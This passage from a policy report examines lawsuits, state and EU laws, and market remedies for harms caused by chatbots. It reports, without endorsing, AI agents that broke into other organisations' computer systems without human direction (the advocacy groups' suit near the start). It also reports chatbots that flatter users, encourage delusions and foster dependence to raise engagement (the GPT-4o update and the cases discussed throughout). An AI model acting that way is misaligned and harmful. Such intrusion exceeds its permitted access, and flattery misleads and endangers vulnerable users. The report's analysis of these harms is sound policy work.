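Eight more states sued on October 14. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's court, so with Florida's suit, nine courts are considering many of the same claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency, and they say it rushed from one model to the next without enough testing.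 The nine courts may well issue conflicting rulings, but OpenAI has to prepare for the least favourable one if it sells the same chatbot everywhere.

| Case | What the plaintiffs blame | Is the chatbot a product? | Speech defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Mainly features | Yes for design claims, in an early ruling | Failed at an early stage, then settlement |
| Raine and the other coordinated cases | Both | OpenAI says no; no final ruling | No final ruling |
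| Florida v. OpenAI | Both | No final ruling | No final ruling |
| The eight states' suits | Both, as part of a deception claim | Matters less, because the main claim is deception | No final ruling |

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They complain about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems without human direction, not about harm to chatbot users, and they ask for a court order rather than damages. If a similar suit over companion features succeeded, it would avoid restraining one company while its rivals carry on.

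### The Los Angeles verdict

The nearest precedent comes from social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms and failed to warn that they could be dangerous for children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026). The jury awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who had become addicted to the platforms.

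The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers challenged the platforms' design instead of the posts on them. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that this helped them get around the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It describes the approach as turning social media harm into a product liability problem, but the jury decided the case on negligence. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023 because she didn't consider the platforms products. If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service, the families will lose the easier route of strict liability, but they could still win on negligence, as the Los Angeles plaintiff did.

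A chatbot case is in some respects easier to bring than a social media case, because Section 230 offers less protection to a company whose own software writes the harmful message, and the whole conversation is usually on record. But there is much less research on the mental health effects of chatbots than on those of social media, and a jury may find it harder to rule out other causes.

Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so it takes in $6 million about every 15 minutes. But the trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) describes it as the first of thousands. If 2,000 plaintiffs each recovered $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

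The effects reached companies outside the trial. Meta, Google and other social media companies settled a school district's claims in May. In June, Meta announced new protections for teenagers, as did Snap, which had settled before the trial began. Meta then settled with the states in August. This is fairly good evidence that suits against individual companies can influence an industry, although Congress was also considering a child safety bill at the time. Nobody has measured what the new protections do, so this isn't evidence that teenagers are safer.

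### What courts can order

A court can order a company to change its practices as well as pay. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements to see what might work for social media and chatbots. Some of the researchers work for Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing OpenAI, so they aren't neutral, but many of their examples come from other industries.

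They conclude from litigation over tobacco, pharmaceuticals and e-cigarettes that damages alone rarely change how a company behaves, especially when it can easily absorb them. But even a company that can easily absorb damages does better by dropping a feature that earns $40 million if it expects to pay $60 million in damages for it. Damages fail to change behavior when the company expects to pay less than it earns, or when the payment covers past conduct and leaves the next sale as profitable as before.

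The opioid cases show that large penalties do not always prevent further offences. An affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, and the company and three executives paid more than $600 million. Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty in 2020, mostly to offences committed after the 2007 plea.

The 1998 tobacco settlement worked differently because the companies' yearly payments depended on how many cigarettes they later sold. The largest manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed, and higher prices discourage smoking. A free chatbot has no price to raise, but a payment that grew with teenagers' hours of use might have a similar effect, since it would make each extra hour less profitable.

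Chapman and colleagues divide court-ordered changes into three groups. Harm prevention changes the product. A court could forbid replies that manipulate users' emotions to keep them talking, limit what a chatbot remembers between sessions, or require a default version for minors that doesn't imitate a human. There are precedents in other industries, such as General Motors' agreement to change its designs after its ignition switches failed. Harm mitigation gives users tools such as parental controls and ways to report problems. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that few people use them, so there is reason to expect little from the parental controls that Snap and Meta announced in June.

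Governance remedies deal with how a company makes decisions, and they come closest to its internal incentives. A court could bar OpenAI from tying product goals or staff pay to the number of daily users, and could appoint an outside monitor to check compliance. If such an order had been in force in April 2025, the team that objected to the flattering version of GPT-4o might have won the argument.

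Chapman and colleagues also recommend universal holdout experiments, in which a company withholds new features from a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else over time. If properly designed, these experiments could supply the missing field data on less flattering chatbots, and a court could make the company publish the results. The recommendations leave out two common remedies: employee training, which hasn't been shown to improve design, and asking users for consent, because people soon stop reading the requests.

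Courts can act quickly when an order is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Redesigning a chatbot by court order would take far longer and probably require technical experts.

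A court order also binds only the company being sued. When the e-cigarette maker Juul withdrew its sweet flavours in 2019, many teenagers switched to disposable e-cigarettes from other makers, which still came in those flavours. If a court banned affectionate replies at one companion app, users could likewise move to rival apps that still offered them, unless the rivals dropped them too for fear of being sued next.

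### Harms that escape the courts

Suppose a flattering chatbot does a dollar's worth of harm to each of 100 million people. The total is $100 million, as in the earlier example, but nobody would hire a lawyer over a dollar. Class actions exist for such cases, but they work best when everyone suffered the same injury in the same way, and each user's conversations are different. A user's friend who never gets an apology because the chatbot took the user's side has even less chance of compensation.

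Serious harms can also escape liability if they are hard to trace. In the earlier illustration, 200,000 ChatGPT users would develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway, and the chatbot adds 10,000 cases. The chance that it caused any particular case is 10,000 out of 210,000, or about 5%. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so on these figures alone all 210,000 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 10,000 illnesses its chatbot caused. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

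Chat logs can overcome this when they are vivid enough, because a jury can read how a chatbot encouraged a delusion or helped with a suicide plan. So companies have most to fear from conversations that look terrible in court, which may not be the ones that do the most harm overall. Companies also benefit from a record of good responses, as OpenAI's count of more than 100 suggestions that Adam seek help shows. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore add more hotline messages without making its chatbot much safer.

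Lawsuits also come late. The Raines' case was still pending in December 2026, ten months after ChatGPT stopped offering the model Adam had used. The threat of damages can influence how a company plans a new feature before there is a verdict on the old one. But executives who will have left before a case reaches trial may not worry much about it.

Liability can fail to deter reckless start-ups while keeping careful ones out of the market. A start-up with $5 million left when it loses a lawsuit can pay only $5 million, whatever the jury awards, so a reckless founder has little reason to fear a larger claim. A careful start-up may be unable to afford insurance or several years of legal fees that OpenAI could easily afford. The market could end up with a few big companies that can pay damages and a changing group of companion-app makers that can't. Requiring insurance would make reckless firms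 pay more of the cost of the harm they cause, but it would also make it harder for careful newcomers to enter.

Lawsuits can also make a company too cautious, because it pays damages when its chatbot harms people but earns nothing extra when it helps them. Some Replika users, for example, said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. If lawsuits make companies end every conversation about despair, some of those people will lose support that was keeping them alive. The risk-benefit test is supposed to account for this, but the people the chatbot helped are usually not in the courtroom with the person it harmed.

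### Lawsuits as pressure on lawmakers

A suit can matter even if the plaintiff loses. Calvert argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that Florida's case probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which supposed problems might need a law. He wrote that in early September, and six weeks later eight more states sued over similar concerns. They may have been copying Florida, although Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement had made them more eager to sue.

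Internal documents may be the most useful thing lawsuits give lawmakers. Adam Zimmerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Bloomberg Law that emails from the social media cases had already come up in legislative hearings. Such documents can show whether employees warned about a design and how much revenue the company expected from keeping it. Outside researchers lack this evidence about chatbots. A company that settles early may keep the documents secret, and a family that needs the money has good reason to accept a settlement.

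Lawmakers can also be slow to act. Cigarette makers settled with the states in 1998, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products until 2009.

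## What do rules on chatbot design achieve when they bind every company?

If the Raines win their case, a court may make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Adam's Law, which California named after their son, will apply to every company that offers children a companion chatbot in the state. Many of its requirements are changes to products, such as switching off a chatbot's long-term memory by default. But the law also changes the market, because a company that switches memory off no longer has to worry that a rival will keep it on and take its users. A design rule with serious fines therefore acts as the penalty in the two-firm game.

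A design rule works only if it covers the products users would switch to and if companies expect somebody to enforce it. It also leaves the reward for engagement in place. If a law bans late-night notifications to children, a company with a target for daily users, like its rivals, can look for another way to bring children back.

### What the rules control

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) sorts chatbot rules by what they try to control. "Locks and blocks" limit exposure. Locks, such as age checks, keep some people away from a chatbot, and blocks stop it from producing certain content, such as encouragement to self-harm. Relational measures deal with unhealthy attachments, which can build up over months even if no single message is harmful. Accountability mechanisms, such as audits, public reports and the right to sue, let outsiders check what a company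 does and hold it liable for failures.

The table sorts the main California and New York laws this way.

| | New York's 2025 companion law | California's SB 243 | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | In force | In force since January 1, 2026 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Limits on exposure | Crisis referrals | Crisis referrals; no sexually explicit material for known minors | Age checks, or child protections for everyone; measures against self-harm and sexual content | Age checks; no encouraging minors to self-harm, no lewd conversations with them |
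| Relational measures | Reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Similar reminders for known minors, with a prompt to take a break | For children, no long-term memory by default, time limits, and measures against flattery, romance and manipulation | No pretending to be human with minors |
| Accountability | No reports or audits | Published crisis protocol, annual reports from July 2027, private lawsuits | Risk assessments, independent audits, private lawsuits | Attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |
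| Covers ChatGPT? | Unclear | Apparently | Probably | Apparently |

The two laws already in force rely mainly on reminders to prevent unhealthy attachment. Fraser and colleagues consider reminders worthwhile because they cost little, but doubt that they will achieve much. People can become intensely attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a program, and some deliberately ignore that because they enjoy the conversation more that way.

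The state Senate passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It goes much further, requiring a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot (Eichen and Leong, 2026). If such a law had been in force in April 2025, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had counted as a substantial modification, the company would probably have needed a written assessment of it.

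The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists the other duties in Adam's Law. Companies will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including "excessive praise or flattery" and emotional manipulation that draws children away from friends and family. Only a parent will be able to change the default limits on time, memory and notifications. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that a June draft set the time limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day.

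The draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". This definition comes about as close as any in these laws to regulating engagement as a goal, and it shows how hard such regulation is. Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged about as many messages with an objective chatbot as with flattering ones. A company could cite results like these to argue that its chatbot's flattery doesn't increase engagement and so isn't sycophancy under the draft's definition, even if it misleads people.

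The duties in all four laws concern a chatbot's replies, its settings and the company's paperwork. A company could comply with them all and still tell its staff to raise daily users by 5%. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 went further, asking companies to keep revenue goals out of decisions about model safety and to judge managers on safety results as well as growth.

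Most of the new duties also protect only children. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked California to extend its bill to users of all ages, but adults will get little beyond crisis referrals and notices that they are talking to software. An adult who is slipping into a delusion will therefore have much less protection than a minor who is at no apparent risk.

### General-purpose chatbots

ChatGPT, the market leader, isn't sold as a companion, but people use it as one, so whether a law covers it can depend on a few words in a definition. New York's 2025 law exempts products "primarily designed and marketed for" research, technical help or efficiency. California's SB 243 exempts only products used solely for such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that SB 243 appears to cover ChatGPT, while the New York law may not. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future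 of Privacy Forum expects companies to remain unsure whether SB 243 covers general-purpose products.

New York's newer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, deals with the problem more directly. It exempts a customer service or research chatbot only if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). ChatGPT will talk about almost anything, so the law seems to cover it regardless of what OpenAI says ChatGPT is for.

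The maximum penalty under that law depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company offers a banned feature to 100,000 teenagers in New York. The maximum is $25,000 if the court counts that as one violation, a trivial sum for a large company, but $2.5 billion if it counts each teenager. The June draft of Adam's Law avoided this uncertainty by setting penalties per child, at up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. New York's attorney general can also threaten other penalties, which could include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

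### Other states and Congress

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who mention suicide to crisis services. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also gave companies further duties toward minors, and New York has since added such duties.

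Those duties generally include reasonable measures against manipulative attempts to increase engagement, such as awarding points for continued use. But in most of these states they apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, so a company may gain by not finding out. Colorado prevents this by requiring companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut has an unusually strict rule forbidding companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number.

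The laws also differ in which products they cover. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation. All the laws put the duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company made the underlying model. A start-up that rents a model for a romance app must therefore meet these duties itself, and its supplier has no duty under these laws to make the model safer for everyone who rents it.

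Exemptions can undo a rule's effect on the market. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to get states to word their chatbot laws to exempt some key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills with an exception for web applications that could exempt Google and Meta. If a law restrained ChatGPT but not Gemini, OpenAI would be in the same position as a company that restrains itself while its competitors do not.

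Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure that would have set binding rules for chatbots. OpenAI may have done this because it wants to be careful but fears losing ground to its rivals, though a company that expects regulation anyway also has good reason to write a weak version first. The advocacy group Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the measure and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and the legislature based Adam's Law partly on their framework.

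Congress has enacted no comparable law. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The SAFE KIDS Act, a June 2026 bill from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental controls (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

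The House passed a broader package on children's online safety in late June by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless". At the end of November, federal law still did not specifically require chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

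### Europe's duty to assess risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to mental wellbeing. It doesn't list forbidden features. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has so far applied these duties to addictive design on social media, not to companion chatbots. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, and said the company "needs to change the basic design of its service". On July 10 it reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) reports that in both cases the Commission objected to core features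 such as infinite scroll and personalised recommendations. The companies can contest these findings before the Commission decides whether they broke the law.

A duty to assess risk can cover features that no legislator thought of, as well as features that do harm only in combination. Memory, affection and a question at the end of every reply might each seem harmless, but together they could keep a lonely person talking all night. The duty also protects adults. But a company can tell at once whether it has obeyed a rule to switch off notifications at midnight, while it may argue for years about whether it has reduced a risk enough. Chapman adds that regulators still have to turn their findings into specific designs and then check that companies build them. He doubts that fines alone will change companies as rich as Meta.

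Chatbots fit the Digital Services Act badly because its strongest duties apply to services that spread users' content to the public or search the web. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared 120.4 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission was considering whether to designate that feature as a very large search engine. Designation would cover search, but not the conversations in which people become attached or deluded. A small companion app would also escape these duties because it falls below the user threshold, even if its design were worse than ChatGPT's.

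The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. But flattery can emerge from training on users' ratings, and Goutbeek expects regulators to struggle to prove a purpose in such cases.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with deceptive and addictive design. In April, Goutbeek expected a proposal in the second half of 2026. The Act would bind nobody until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which usually takes more than a year after the proposal. Goutbeek wants the Act to impose a duty of care towards people who use AI for emotional support, whatever purpose the product is marketed for, ban guilt-inducing replies to users who try to leave, and require companies to plan for the distress that withdrawing a companion can cause.

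He also proposes independent safety ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test results for new cars since 1997. After the Rover 100 got one star that year, demand collapsed and its maker stopped producing it. Five-star cars later had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, though careful drivers may also be more likely to buy safer cars. Ratings would help chatbot users, who can't judge a product's safety for themselves. But they might change the chatbot market less than the car market, because many people like the flattery that would lower a chatbot's rating, while no one enjoys having a weak car body.

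### Approval, recall and a general duty of care

The American laws mostly prohibit specific chatbot behaviors. Brookings proposes instead that companies be required to prove a companion chatbot is safe before selling it, as drug makers are. It argues that most existing bills address missing guardrails but neglect two other harms: designs that create dependence, and the loss of social skills when a chatbot replaces practice with people. An approval process could cover all three.

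Brookings treats recall as the more urgent power because so many companion chatbots are already on sale. It argues that the proposed "bans" on companions for minors are really recalls, since a company could redesign its product and bring it back. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and the power to order one works mainly by giving companies a reason to test carefully beforehand.

Approval suits drugs better than software, because a drug stays the same after its trials while a chatbot may change every few weeks. A company that needed approval for every update might delay safety fixes as well as risky new features, but if only new products needed approval, an update like the one to GPT-4o could go unreviewed. As a compromise, Adam's Law requires an assessment of substantial changes but doesn't make the company wait for permission.

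A recall is technically easier for software than for cars. OpenAI, for example, restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. But unlike a car recall, withdrawing a chatbot can cause grief, as some Replika users experienced when the company removed a feature. A regulator would need to plan for that before ordering a popular companion off the market.

A statutory duty of care would let companies sell first but require them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress impose this duty towards minors, backed by safety evaluations with published results. Families can already sue for negligence when a company fails to take reasonable care, so the published evaluations are the more important part of the proposal. They would give parents and regulators evidence before anyone was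 hurt, and make it harder for a company to say later that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

Character.AI's bankruptcy supports the case for rules that apply before anyone sues. The company filed in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. People with claims against a bankrupt company may recover little, but a statutory duty would apply to whoever offered the technology to children next.

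Fraser and colleagues want a broader duty, left open-ended so that companies can't satisfy it by following a checklist. They warn that the United Kingdom started with a similar idea for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules, because companies wanted to know what they would be liable for. That is reasonable, since a company can't easily budget for an undefined duty. But if the rules specify exactly which features are forbidden, companies can also work out which ones they can still use to keep people talking.

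### Objections and replies

The First Amendment is the most serious legal obstacle to such rules in the United States. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the draft of Adam's Law invited censorship because its ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to follow. Huddleston argues that banning chatbots would restrict the expression of the people who design and use them, and that requiring chatbots to identify themselves as chatbots is a milder alternative.

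Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that constitutional protection may weaken when software composes words that no person has chosen. They relied on a 2024 opinion that Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote only for herself, and no authoritative ruling has settled the point. The staff also argued that the bill mostly covers things an adult could get into legal trouble for saying to a child. That is true of sexual messages and encouragement to commit suicide, but not of excessive praise. The flattery rule is therefore probably the most exposed to challenge, while limits on memory, notifications and session length look safer because they apply whatever the chatbot writes.

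As with Meta's settlement, age checks threaten adults' privacy. California tries to limit the risk with a signal from the user's device, which tells an app only whether the person is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. That won't always work in a web browser, where the state's proposed rules would allow companies to estimate age from a face, check government identification or use cryptographic proof of age. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A company can avoid age checks in California by giving everyone the child version, but few will want to limit paying adults to a child's daily allowance.

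Some children may lose a useful product. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a total ban for minors. Adam's Law could have a similar effect, since a company that identifies and excludes minors escapes most of the law's duties. For a company that earns little from teenagers, excluding them may be cheaper than risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Huddleston points out that an exemption for educational products would cover a dedicated tutoring app but not a general-purpose chatbot that a student uses for tutoring. EFF makes a related complaint about another federal bill in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

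Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, a complaint American Innovators Network makes about the California bill. If assessments and audits cost a hypothetical $500,000 a year, a start-up with 50,000 users would pay $10 per user, while a company with a billion users would pay a twentieth of a cent. Exempting small companies would be a poor answer, because start-ups' companion apps may be among the riskiest products. Requiring an audit every two years, as Oakland Privacy suggests, would roughly halve the cost of audits without exempting anyone.

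A state can't easily control a company abroad, or a person who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer. If users switch to their chatbots, the rules could lose part of their benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects teenagers to move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and takes the popularity of romantic role-play apps as a sign that they already do.

Australia has the most developed industry-wide rules. Its online safety code applies to chatbot companies and to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must require their customers to follow the code, which carries penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's approach the most balanced of those they compared, though one of the three researchers holds an honorary advisory position with the regulator that enforces the code. The code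 is strong on age checks and accountability but has few measures that explicitly address users' relationships with chatbots.

### Evidence of compliance and effects

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether these laws reduce harm. TechNet, an industry group that opposed parts of Adam's Law, told California's legislature in 2026 that there was "no empirical record" for judging whether SB 243 was working. TechNet had an interest in delay, but SB 243 was only about six months old, and most of the other state laws hadn't taken effect.

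Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens is the closest thing to a check on compliance. In October 2026 the group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed to reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. By then SB 243, which requires a protocol for crisis referrals, had been in force for more than nine months. The result suggests that a company can have a protocol its chatbot doesn't always follow. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because a campaign group's test isn't a legal finding, and this group had sponsored the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed.

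The first annual reports under California's SB 243 are due from July 2027 and will include the number of crisis referrals. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if chatbots got better at recognising distress, if more users were distressed, or if companies started showing hotline messages to anyone who sounded sad.

A better opportunity to study the rules' effects will come in 2027, when nine states' laws take effect while many other states have none. Researchers could compare teenagers' chatbot use, emergency visits and moves to unregulated apps in both groups of states before and after the laws begin, much as Lang and colleagues compared searches for pornography sites. If companies apply the strictest state's rules nationwide, the comparison will be weaker because teenagers everywhere would get the same product, but it would also show that a few states can change the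 market for everyone.

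## Can regulators reduce harm by changing business models or market structure?

Design rules leave companies with the same incentive to keep people talking. Regulators could try to change that incentive by limiting advertising, making chatbots easier to leave, weakening dominant firms or funding a chatbot that doesn't have to make money. Governments have hardly tried any of these measures on chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

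### Limits and taxes on advertising

Goutbeek wants the EU to keep advertising out of AI products that people use for therapy or emotional support. OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, but his restriction would apply to the whole product. To carry ads, a company would have to show that its chatbot doesn't respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. ChatGPT does both, so it couldn't show ads even in conversations about shopping.

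The main objection is that ads pay for free access. Goutbeek replies that if chatbot therapy works, health services should test and provide it, and if it doesn't, losing it is no great injustice. But many people use free chatbots for other things, and they would lose out too. After the UK banned junk food ads around children's television in 2007, commercial broadcasters spent less on children's programmes, although their spending was already falling. ChatGPT's ad revenue is still small. At the end of August, it was running at $1 billion a year, less than a dollar per user.

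As a fallback, Goutbeek proposes banning only paid influence inside a chatbot's answers. He wants legislators to act while the big companies still say they don't sell such influence, because those companies have no revenue from it to defend. The ban would protect shoppers from biased advice if violations could be detected. It would do little about flattery, since a chatbot could comply and still flatter people to keep them talking and show them more labelled ads.

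In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Stucke would require companies to get people's consent before using data about their behaviour to target ads at them. The closest example is Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. He reports that most people choose privacy when asked clearly. Apple's prompt doesn't cover what a company learns inside its own app, which for a chatbot includes everything the user types. Stucke wants privacy laws to cover that data too. Even then, a company could choose ads based on the current conversation without keeping a profile, and a single conversation about debt can reveal a lot.

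A tax would allow advertising but make it less profitable. Maryland taxes digital advertising at rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Suppose an extra hour of conversation earns a chatbot company 10 cents from ads and costs it 6 cents in computing. A 10% tax on the revenue cuts the profit from 4 cents to 3, so the company still has an incentive to prolong conversations. The tax would have to exceed 40% for the extra hour to lose money, or 80% if computing costs fell to 2 cents.

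Companies may also pass the tax on to customers. After the UK introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Google added 2% to its bills for ads shown there. Advertisers therefore paid at least part of the tax, and Google had little reason to change its products.

Limiting or taxing ads can't remove incentives that don't come from advertising. Replika relied mainly on subscriptions when it restored erotic role-play for its existing users, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update before ChatGPT carried any ads. The case for restricting or taxing ads is therefore mostly about preventing a future problem.

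### Making chatbots easier to leave

Data portability lets people take their data to a competing service. People who leave Facebook lose touch with friends who stay. Chatbot users don't have that problem, but Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment ties them to a chatbot, and that longer memories will make switching harder. He wants companies to let users take a companion's data elsewhere, which he expects to help competition, soften the grief when a companion shuts down and make it easier to withdraw an unsafe model. OpenAI might have faced less protest over withdrawing GPT-4o if people could have moved what mattered to them into another chatbot.

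But portability makes it just as easy to leave a chatbot that has become safer. In the displacement formula, it could raise the share of users who move to a worse substitute. Imported chats can also make the new chatbot less safe. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies when given more of an earlier delusional conversation. Someone who imports a year of chats about a secret mission might therefore restart the delusion with a chatbot that would have responded sensibly without them. A portability rule could cover facts and preferences but leave out transcripts, although deeply attached users would probably want the transcripts most.

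The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires portability and some interoperability from "gatekeepers", very large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. WhatsApp, for instance, has to let its users exchange messages with users of other messaging services that ask to connect. The first two services to connect in Europe, BirdyChat and Haiket, were little known, so the right to connect hasn't by itself produced a serious rival.

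The EU's Digital Markets Act covers chatbots only in part. It applies to ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for chatbots. When the European Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, it didn't list any chatbots among their regulated services. The Act covers AI features inside Google Search because it covers Google Search. ChatGPT has enough European users to pass the Act's threshold of 45 million a month, but the Commission would also have to classify it as one of the ten services, most plausibly a search engine or a virtual assistant.

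The Act can also help chatbot companies that compete with the gatekeepers. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data, including whether chatbot companies qualify for that data. These duties could make it easier to compete with Gemini, but they don't require competing chatbots to be safer.

### Antitrust action against Google and Meta

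In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search. His final judgment of December 2025 imposed three kinds of remedy, according to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026). Google's contracts to be the default service on phones and browsers can last at most one year. Google must share with eligible competitors its index of the web and some data on how people search. It must also license its search results and text ads to them. A competitor can use the licence for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and that share is meant to fall over five years.

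The data and the licences are the useful part of the remedies for AI firms. A chatbot that looks things up needs an index of the web, which few companies can build, so the data and licences could help an eligible newcomer give more accurate answers. But Google can still pay to be the default for both search and AI services. Soon after the judgment, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to build Gemini into Siri. Sharma, whose research on the remedies received money from a Google competitor, doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic can do much to erode Google's power without further intervention. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, and both sides have appealed.

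These remedies could reduce invented facts, but they could also increase the pressure on companies to make chatbots that flatter users. A company whose chatbot comes with the phone gets users without having to please them, and it would have to work harder to keep them if the default deals ended.

The dispute over WhatsApp is about which AI assistants can reach its users. Meta changed its terms, which kept other companies' assistants off WhatsApp and left only its own. It later offered rivals access for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to let rivals back in during the Commission's investigation. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and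 Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the same terms.

Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The Commission's full decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

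The order shows that a competition authority can act before a market settles, although authorities rarely do. If Meta complies, people who distrust its chatbot can now use another one without leaving WhatsApp. But the Commission acted to protect competition, not users' mental health. An access rule like this gives careful chatbots no advantage over those that encourage delusions, because encouraging delusions does not make a chatbot more harmful to competition.

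### Separating the assistant from the shop

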